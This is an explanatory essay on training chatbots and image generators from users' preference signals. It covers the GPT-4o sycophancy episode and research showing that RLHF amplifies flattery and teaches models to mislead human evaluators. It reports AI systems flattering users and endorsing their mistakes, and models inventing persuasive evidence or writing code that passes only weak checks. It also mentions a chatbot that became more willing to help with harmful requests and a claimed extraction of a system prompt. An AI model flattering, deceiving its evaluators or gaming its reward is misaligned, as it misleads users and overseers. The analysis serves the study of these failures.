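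Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* that if both pictures in a pair come from a generator, the training signal is limited by what that generator can do. They show examples from Pick-a-Pic in which the chosen picture still has implausible details or strange colours. The label correctly identifies the better picture, but the pair gives the generator no example of a good one.

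Chen and colleagues' alternative uses no votes. They start with professional photographs and keep the more colourful ones. Software finds the part of each photograph that draws the eye, and an older image model repaints that part, usually making it worse. The original is then treated as the winner of the pair. Because most of the picture stays the same, the pair shows fairly precisely what went wrong, much like the designers' edits to app screens. They first train the generator to produce images more like the photographs, then apply Diffusion-DPO to the pairs. They report that, with only 512 pairs, the method was competitive with existing preference methods on automatic measures. It also improved generators that had already been trained on preferences.

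A generator's typical picture is usually much worse than its best one. Using PickScore to select better pictures that the same model could already produce improved results, and training can make such pictures more common. Choosing between a generator's outputs cannot supply pictures that it never makes.

Comparing 512 pairs with hundreds of thousands of votes also exaggerates how much human judgement is saved, because photographers and website curators had already rejected many pictures before the researchers collected any, and the first stage of training uses the photographs directly. Keeping only the colourful ones adds a preference for colour, which people choosing quickly may already favour too much.

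### Chatbots trained on Arena's data

The evidence for text is weaker. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena's public ranking, includes a training experiment with three copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model from the company Cohere. All three trained for the same number of steps on about 166,000 examples. The only difference was how many of those examples came from Arena, with the rest drawn from a general collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks:

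| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard's 500 questions came from Arena's visitors, and the AI judge compared each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. Replacing 70% of the training data with Arena data more than doubled the win rate, though the researchers had not tried to find the best settings. Neither model trained with Arena data beat the one without it on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

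The comparison is unusually well controlled because the amount of training was the same each time. But the experiment relied on supervised training, which doesn't use losing answers, so it tests the value of Arena's questions and answers more than that of its votes. A company could get much of the same benefit by collecting users' questions and paying experts to answer them.

The test used to measure the improvement also resembled the training data. Arena's visitors often repeat questions, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month. The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and may be a form of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test rather than the skill it is meant to measure. Arena's mix of topics, for example, can be quite uneven. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions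 mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

The flat MMLU result is weaker evidence against Arena data than it may seem. A language model acquires most of its general knowledge before this stage of training, so a different mixture of conversations probably would not add much. The score also dropped with 30% Arena data and then mostly recovered with 70%, which doesn't suggest steady harm. Neither benchmark measures whether the models became more useful for the tasks that ordinary chatbot users bring, which would have been a better test.

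*RSI Arena*, a more recent experiment, did use votes. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. In a second stage, each agent received the comparisons and votes involving its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Visitors to a new comparison site then judged the results against a fixed reference, a chatbot that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model.

After an adjustment for length and formatting, eight of the ten chatbots had narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to about 54%. The largest gain was by a chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which went from 207 points behind to 35 behind. That would raise its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's from about 23% to 45%. Its median answer also grew from 61 tokens to 508. The short answers may well have left out things that visitors needed,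 so the extra length could be a real improvement, but the votes alone aren't enough to confirm that.

The median change in benchmark score was only 2 points, on a scale where the base model scores 0 and NVIDIA's chatbot scores 100. The chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks. One of the chatbots also became much more willing to help with harmful requests.

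The paper concludes that feedback from people helped most of the agents. But all ten received the votes, so nobody knows what they would have achieved with three more days of training and no votes. Each chatbot also received only about 300 votes on average, before the researchers removed unreliable ones. The voters had come to compare chatbots, so they represent casual users poorly.

### Meta's live test with hearts

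The best test inside a real product used single reactions rather than pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's AI assistant on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can add to a message by holding a finger on it. Users added them without a side-by-side prompt, and to only about one message in a thousand.

The researchers also considered thumbs, and checked how each signal related to whether new users were still active one to two weeks later. When the share of a person's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, their odds of returning were 8% higher. For a thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. This comparison helped the team choose a signal, but it doesn't show that hearts make people return, since someone who enjoys a chatbot is likely to do both.

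They then trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict the chance of a heart. Because each record contained one answer and not two, the training compared that prediction with what the user did:

```
loss = − log P(heart)          if the user gave a heart
loss = − log( 1 − P(heart) )   if the user did not
```

The team raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10% to give the reward model enough examples. Given one new message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the correlation between the model's average score for a version and the change in hearts during that version's live test was 0.95. A company could use such a model to decide which versions to test or release, even if it never trained a chatbot on the model's scores.

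For the training itself, Han and colleagues made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to predicted hearts. All three also trained on a helpfulness score and a safety score, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The team then randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages with "bye" |
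|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from tests before the release, and the change in hearts comes from the live test. A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

Random assignment makes this test stronger than the others. The three groups were alike on average and used the chatbot in the same period, so if one version received more hearts, the cause was the version or chance. A company that only compared hearts before and after releasing a new version couldn't rule out the effect of a holiday, a news event or a change in who was using the product.

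Chance is harder to rule out for the smaller gain. Han and colleagues' 95% interval for it runs from about 1% to 19%, but their calculation treats every message as independent. They randomly assigned people rather than individual messages to versions, and someone who likes giving hearts may give several. If such habits made the results only about 17% more variable than the formula assumes, the smaller gain would no longer be significant by the usual test. The larger gain would remain significant unless the results were about nine times as variable.

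The test shows that training on predicted hearts made users give more hearts, but not that the chatbot became better, because hearts were both the training signal and the measure of success. With random assignment, the team could have compared how many people in each group came back, but they mention retention and trust only as signals for future work.

The other measurements suggest a narrower change. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its answers barely changed in length. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so the researchers expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style. It also tended to score justified refusals lower, which few users mark with a heart.

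Some of the extra hearts came from saying goodbye. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as an average message to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often than the baseline and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the greater weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish.

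How the versions rank depends on the measure. The third version was the best of the three by hearts but the worst by the helpfulness score, which is based on experts' preferences. Its helpfulness score was 16% below the baseline. This doesn't prove that users were wrong, because experts may undervalue warmth in a conversation about a break-up. Han and colleagues thought the second version struck the better balance.

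The test would have been more informative with a fourth group, using the baseline chatbot with an instruction to be warmer but no training on reactions. If that chatbot had received as many hearts, the developers would have learned little from the million conversations except that people like a friendly tone.

### Users against annotators and AI labels

No published experiment appears to have compared casual users' choices with paid annotators' choices by training the same model on equal numbers of pairs from each group, or on sets of pairs that cost the same to collect.

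For images, the closest evidence comes from Kirstain and colleagues, who tested two rival reward models on the same Pick-a-Pic choices. ImageReward, trained on 136,892 comparisons by crowd workers who followed written criteria, correctly predicted 61.1% of the users' choices. The Human Preference Score, trained on only about 25,000 choices from a public chat server for users of image generators, correctly predicted 66.7%.

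This comparison doesn't show that a user's choice is more useful than a crowd worker's label, even for predicting what other users will choose, because the reward models also differed in size, design and the pictures they were trained on. Kirstain and colleagues left separating these causes to future work. The test also favoured training on users' choices. Crowd workers' labels might have been more useful on a test of whether pictures met written criteria.

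Wallace and colleagues tested AI-generated labels more directly by also training a version of Diffusion-DPO on preferences from automatic scorers, and they report results comparable to those from human preferences. One of the scorers, PickScore, had itself been trained on the users' choices, so the comparison doesn't fully separate human labels from AI labels. Relabelling pairs with PickScore replaces each person's choice with a prediction based on everybody's. This can remove some random noise, but it would also remove individual tastes and keep any bias that the users shared.

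For text, *Arena Learning* (2024) replaces users' votes with simulated contests between chatbots. Training on data from these contests raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on a standard AI-judged test from 8.2% to 34.2%. This shows that a developer can improve a model without users' choices, but AI judges have faults too, and the result doesn't show how this method compares with training on real votes.

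Han and colleagues tested whether labeling single answers works as well as comparing two. They took crowd workers' comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, kept one answer at random from each pair, and marked it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers picked the better answer in new pairs only about 3% less often than one trained on the full comparisons, and the gap narrowed with more data. Side-by-side prompts may therefore have less of an advantage over simple reactions than the theory suggests. But the marks came from comparisons, so they didn't depend on each user's own standards, as a real thumbs-up does.

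A fair comparison of label sources would show the same pairs of answers to the person who asked the question, a paid annotator and an AI judge. Researchers would then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and test the copies on outcomes that none of the three groups had judged, such as whether code runs or a stain comes out. The result could depend on whether the researchers collected equal numbers of labels or spent equal amounts on each source. If users have an attentiveness of 0.5, they need about four times as many labels as fully attentive annotators to reveal the same preference, so equal numbers would favour the annotators. At that attentiveness, users would have the advantage under equal spending if each of their choices cost the company less than a quarter as much as an annotator's, as long as the errors were random and not a shared bias.

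## What happened when ChatGPT was trained on its users' choices?

ChatGPT collects far more side-by-side choices than any of these experiments did, but OpenAI has published little about how it uses them. Most of what we know comes from its posts about a failed update in April 2025 and from newspaper interviews with employees, many of them unnamed. Both concern GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025.

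### Millions of comparisons a day

OpenAI's help pages do not make clear whether the company trains its models on users' side-by-side choices. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT showed users head-to-head comparisons millions of times a day, and that OpenAI trained the model on a signal distilled from their choices (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*; reposted on a blog by Low, 2025, as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization".

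One person who worked on the model described what sounds like ordinary RLHF. OpenAI trains a language model on the comparisons to match users' preferences, and then "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". The reporters don't say how many pairs OpenAI used, or how much weight LUPO had relative to other rewards.

Early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals gained little on the company's internal tests of science and reasoning. When OpenAI put an anonymous version on Arena, it did far better than expected, according to the article Low reposted, and GPT-4o went on to top the ranking with record scores. Arena's visitors make the same kind of choice that LUPO learns from, so their votes show that the training achieved its aim but not that the answers became more useful. But the internal tests could miss real improvements, because a chatbot might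 get much better at drafting emails without answering more physics questions correctly.

The reporters' sources also said that the approach greatly increased daily active users by internal counts, and one called the increase a "'wow' bump". The article gives no figure, and some of the growth may have come from GPT-4o's ability to handle speech and images rather than from training on users' choices. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

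The Journal repeated the main claim in February 2026, in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima republished. The article said that users chose between "slightly different answers" and that researchers used these preferences to train updates to GPT-4o. It disclosed that the Journal's owner has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI. Both Journal articles appear to rely on the same sources, so the second adds little independent confirmation.

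### How the April 2025 update passed its tests

OpenAI builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how the company chose an update to GPT-4o. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving these versions to different groups of users and comparing how the groups responded. The clear winner was a version that staff came to call HH. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

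OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to a new version and judge how it feels, a step it calls a "vibe check". A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

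OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is milder. It reports that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results, but they give different impressions of how clearly staff had identified the problem.

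OpenAI's Model Spec, its written rules for how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but its release process had no test for it. The update generally did well on the other tests, and the A/B results were favourable. OpenAI released it despite a few people's doubts, and later called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT flattered them absurdly. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it told a user who was joking about a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, known internally as GG. The restoration took about 24 hours.

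Users may have liked HH in the A/B test but complained after its release because flattery is pleasant at first and becomes tiresome over a weekend of use. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Alternatively, the people who complained online may have had different tastes from most users. OpenAI hasn't published satisfaction figures from before and after the release, so we can't tell whether most users disliked HH or only a vocal minority did.

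### Several changes at once

OpenAI's May post attributes the flattery to a combination of changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of past conversations and more recent data. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this had probably made the flattery worse.

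Changes that look harmless separately can do this when combined. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer about the cereal cafe 1 point more than a flattering one, and two proposed changes each give the flattering answer an extra 0.6 points. Either change alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.4 points, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so training pushes the model towards it. OpenAI hasn't published its actual rewards or their weights.

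Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis. They write that teams at OpenAI examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. That fits the thumbs data OpenAI named, but it could also fit other kinds of feedback.

The system prompt may also have contributed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the update's prompt. According to Fortune (2025), it included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI said that its Sunday change to the prompt removed much of the harm. This shows that instructions could reduce the flattery, but not that the earlier instructions caused it.

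### What this says about side-by-side choices

The accounts describe several kinds of user feedback, and the phrase "user signals" can cover all of them:

| Feedback | What it was used for | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head choices | Training GPT-4o and its updates | Unnamed staff, in the Wall Street Journal |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | An additional reward in the April update | OpenAI |
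| Exchanges that users liked | Training HH, with too much weight | The New York Times |
| Side-by-side choices, thumbs and usage | A/B tests before a release | OpenAI |

OpenAI therefore named thumbs data, which produce no preference pairs, as one of several likely causes, but did not name side-by-side choices. In its two posts, the company did not mention LUPO or say whether side-by-side choices were among HH's rewards. They may have been, given what staff told the Journal, but OpenAI has published no test that separates the effects of the choices and the thumbs. To test this, researchers would train copies of the same model with and without each signal, then measure how much each copy flattered people.

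The episode is stronger evidence about release decisions. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences among the measures in its A/B tests, and the employees who spoke to the Times said that users preferred HH's responses. Those preferences didn't reveal the flattery to the company, and a measure that rewards flattery isn't a reliable way to detect it. Users' choices also made the problem worse if the rejected candidates were less flattering.

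The additional thumbs reward can't explain flattery in GG, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, because the reward arrived later, with HH. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as writing that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic. According to the Times, these included GG, which OpenAI restored partly because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

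The order of events rules out one explanation for GG's flattery but doesn't establish another. LUPO is a plausible one, because the Journal's sources say OpenAI used it to train GPT-4o's updates. But GG could also have learned to flatter from hired annotators' preferences, from its system prompt, or from thumbs data that OpenAI had already used in another way. In its April post, the company said it incorporates signals such as thumbs when it teaches its models to follow the Model Spec.

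### What happened to some heavy users

The flattery may have had serious effects. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. By February 2026, a California judge had decided to consolidate 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, breakdowns and at least one killing. According to To Vima, most of the 300 cases of delusions collected by the Human Line Project, a support group, involved GPT-4o.

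Case reports can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. GPT-4o was also the default model for most of the period, so it would appear in most cases even if it were no more harmful than other models. OpenAI and others say it is still unclear how much chatbots contribute to these illnesses. Some doctors think a chatbot that tells vulnerable people what they want to hear can trigger or worsen an illness.

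After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate shows how many users may be vulnerable, but not how many were harmed, because there is no matching figure for GPT-4o or for similar people who don't use chatbots. A group this small could suffer severe harm without changing the result of an A/B test.

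### What OpenAI promised to change

In its April 2025 post, OpenAI said it would collect and use feedback in ways that gave heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its May post, it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a version over its behaviour even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give testers' impressions more weight, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. According to the article Low reposted, OpenAI also adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

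Long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Return rates are not enough, because HH did well on them too, and so would a chatbot that kept lonely people talking for hours. To catch the problem, OpenAI would need to know whether the advice turned out well, or what users thought of it some weeks later.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", and at first it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. Platformer described a large user backlash over the sudden loss of access, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

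In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to the Times. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

Altman followed with a "code red" memo on 1 December, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Schechner and colleagues report that he asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of Arena's ranking. By their account, Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of such training and could now benefit from its popularity. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer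 "without it becoming overly agreeable".

The memo doesn't show that OpenAI returned to its earlier training method. "Better use" could mean giving users' choices more weight, but it could also mean filtering out careless ones or correcting for flattery. The example of Arena's ranking is still a reason for concern, because a model can climb it by becoming more appealing without becoming more accurate.

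### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

Some users remained attached to GPT-4o long after it became notorious for flattery. Fortune (2026) quoted a post in which one user wrote that other models only say "I love you", but "only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship with his parents. Others described romantic relationships with it.

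These users had talked to GPT-4o for months, knew the criticism, and still chose it over newer models, which is evidence against the idea that people like flattery only when they see it briefly. Some may have depended on it in a way that harmed them, while others may have benefited, and a single default model can't suit both groups. In October 2025, Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it caused others harm "they really didn't want".

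On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. People briefed on the decision told the Journal, To Vima's source, that another reason was that OpenAI officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions over its removal.

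OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o users had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. People who want warmth can ask for it, so OpenAI has less need to infer how much warmth users want from their pooled choices and apply the result to everyone. These settings don't protect people who choose a warmer chatbot and are worse off for it.

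### Has the flattery gone?

OpenAI says that GPT-5 cut sycophantic answers by more than two thirds compared with earlier versions, according to Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* (roughly, "OpenAI may finally fix ChatGPT's biggest problem"). Outside research gives some support for an improvement. Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found changes in safety between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. These results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing how OpenAI uses feedback, because the company also worked with mental health professionals and changed much else about its models.

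Users still disagree about whether ChatGPT flatters them. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five informal tests in which the writer tried to provoke flattery. When the writer claimed that social media had made people happier, ChatGPT only partly agreed. When the writer claimed the opposite in a new chat, ChatGPT replied "Broadly, yes", then added qualifications. The difference could reflect slight sycophancy, or ChatGPT may rate the second claim as better supported.

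### Paid reviewers of real conversations

OpenAI uses contractors as well as users to judge real conversations. Cox's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026) drew on leaked internal documents to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* adds that OpenAI hired hundreds of contractors for the project, reportedly at more than $50 an hour. They mark answers down for flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and stock AI phrases. They score each answer from 1 to 7 and give reasons, according to Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese account of Cox's report, *Hàng trăm người được thuê đánh giá hội thoại trên ChatGPT* (roughly, "Hundreds of people hired to rate ChatGPT conversations").

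OpenAI can tell these paid annotators to penalise flattery that a user might reward. But they judge other people's conversations, and one reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The reports don't say how much weight OpenAI gives these scores compared with users' choices, so we can't tell whether the scores could outweigh a strong user preference for flattery.

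The reviewers also don't check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so a confident answer with a subtle error could satisfy both the user and the reviewer. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks accuracy.

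## How can training for quick approval make a model worse?

When users slightly prefer agreeable answers, training on their choices can produce a chatbot that agrees almost every time. RLHF can make the more popular kind of answer much more common than it was among users' choices, because training keeps favoring it until the penalty for drifting from the original model outweighs the gain in score.

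### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The chatbot flatters half the time and is frank the other half, and users pick the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.20. The best solution to the RLHF objective then gives:

```
odds of flattery after training = odds before × exp( score gap / β )
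```

The result depends on β, the price of drift, and on how often the chatbot flattered to begin with:

| β | Starting at 50% flattery | Starting at 10% flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

Consider a chatbot that flatters users 50% of the time before training, and users who choose the flattering output in 55% of comparisons. After training, the chatbot flatters users 55% of the time with β = 1, matching their choices, but 98% of the time with β = 0.05.

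The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned the gap exactly and that training reaches the best solution. It also assumes that all flattering answers share one score and all frank answers share another. DPO has the same best solution, so the calculation applies to it too.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a more general rule that lets scores vary within each kind of answer. They give each answer a weight of exp(score/β) and prove that flattery increases exactly when the average weight of the flattering answers is higher than that of the frank ones. When β is low, high-scoring answers have such large weights that they can determine whether flattery increases.

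For example, suppose nine in ten flattering answers are mild, and users pick a mild one over a frank answer 55% of the time. The tenth gushes, and users pick it only 5% of the time. The average flattering answer then scores about 0.1 points below the frank one. Very gentle training (β = 10) reduces flattery from 50% to 49.8%. Stronger training (β = 0.1) raises it to 87%, because the gushing answers disappear and the mild ones become much more common.

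To measure how often reward models score flattery above correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief to each. They generated 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made the chatbot endorse mistakes more often, and the effect grew with the number of answers. On the other questions, the same procedure made it correct mistakes more often. Preference training can therefore make a model more honest or more flattering, depending on the question.

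These tests didn't isolate casual users' choices. Shapira and colleagues suspect that flattery would be worse if the person who wrote the question also judged the answers, as casual users do, but they haven't tested this.

The same mathematics applies to any feature that users slightly favour, such as length or a confident tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar reasoning for biases that come from changes in a rater's state.

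### Making drift or agreement more expensive

The simplest remedy is to raise β, but this also weakens the useful lessons in the data. Suppose users pick accurate answers over inaccurate ones 73% of the time, a score gap of 1, and that accuracy and flattery are unrelated. If the chatbot starts at 50% on both, training gives:

| β | Accurate answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 88% |
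| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |

The middle setting keeps most of the gain in accuracy and avoids most of the flattery. It works because users in this example respond more strongly to accuracy than to flattery. If users can't spot errors, accuracy may affect their choices less than flattery does, and then every value of β increases flattery more than accuracy.

A more targeted remedy is to subtract points from answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing flattery. In the first example, that penalty is 0.20, which cancels the score gap. They haven't tested this version, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty reduced flattery.

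Applying the penalty requires software that can detect when an answer endorses a mistake. This is difficult when the answer only implies the endorsement, for instance by leaving out contrary facts. Training with the penalty could also teach a chatbot to endorse mistakes in ways the software misses.

### When the score rises and quality falls

So far we have assumed that the reward model matches users' preferences perfectly. A real reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar outputs. If training steers the chatbot towards such outputs, it can lead to overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

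Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

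At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the smaller model's score continued to climb. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score well, one for choosing the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

```
best of n:               gold score = d · ( a − c · d )
reinforcement learning:  gold score = d · ( a − c · log d )

d = √KL
```

Here d measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, where the gold score is set to 0. The constant a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and c reflects how soon the improvement reverses. Both depend on the reward model and the method.

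With illustrative values of a = 1 and c = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at 1.0 when the chatbot picks from about 150 answers and falls to 0.66 when it picks from 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same spread as quality, each extra point of score still brings half a point of quality on average. Such noise makes optimisation less effective but doesn't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must be involved, such as noise with a different distribution or a score that stops tracking quality in unfamiliar outputs.

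The gold judge was perfectly consistent, and every label matched its scores. Quality fell only because the smaller reward models were imperfect copies of it. Casual users' choices add a second problem, since even a reward model that copied their preferences perfectly would reward flattery or length.

More data helps with the first problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and beyond that point more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much each extra comparison helps, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out this gap. A company with millions of choices can therefore expect to train further before quality falls, but can't easily calculate how much further.

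Gao and colleagues' experiments also give a reason to doubt the drift penalty, which worked much like stopping the training early. At the same distance from the starting model, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warn that other training settings might give a different result. If their result is typical, a developer who uses the penalty still needs some measure other than the reward model to find where quality peaks.

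DPO has the same problem, even though it leaves out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between drift and win rate, but didn't prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

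### Wrong answers that look right

The training can also produce models that mislead people, as Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

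One version of the reading model was trained with a reward model built from 38,716 preference pairs from Arena, and the other with people's judgements of answers and arguments from the same kind of reading task. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated people who check code with a few easy examples.

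The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the model had been through RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers:

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in approval of all answers |
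|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Reading, judgements from the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved. A developer who relied on these evaluators would have seen progress in all three cases, but mostly because wrong answers had become more convincing.

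The evaluators' carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The readers used the full three minutes before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. After RLHF, the reading model invented more persuasive evidence and contradicted itself less often. The programs became harder to read but passed the students' few tests more often. One faulty program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 27% of the full set. An earlier program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

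The Arena result is the most relevant to casual users, because the training signal came from people much like them. The evaluators were paid and had a reason to be careful, so someone who glances at two answers for a few seconds might do worse. But the reading task asked the model to argue for its answer, which leaves more room for persuasion than most everyday questions. The models were also small, and the evaluators judged single answers instead of choosing between two.

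### Adding checks of accuracy

Wen and colleagues also tested training that rewards only correct answers. They rewarded the reading model for choosing the right answer and the programming model for passing all the tests. On a sample of 160 questions for each task, accuracy improved and the evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training for approval.

The evaluators didn't approve of the more accurate models much more often, and in one case approved less often. The reading model had learned to choose the right answer but not to explain it well, and many evaluators said they were unsure. A developer who judged the two kinds of training by approval alone might therefore have picked the less accurate model. Rewarding both accuracy and clear explanation might avoid this, but the experiment didn't test that.

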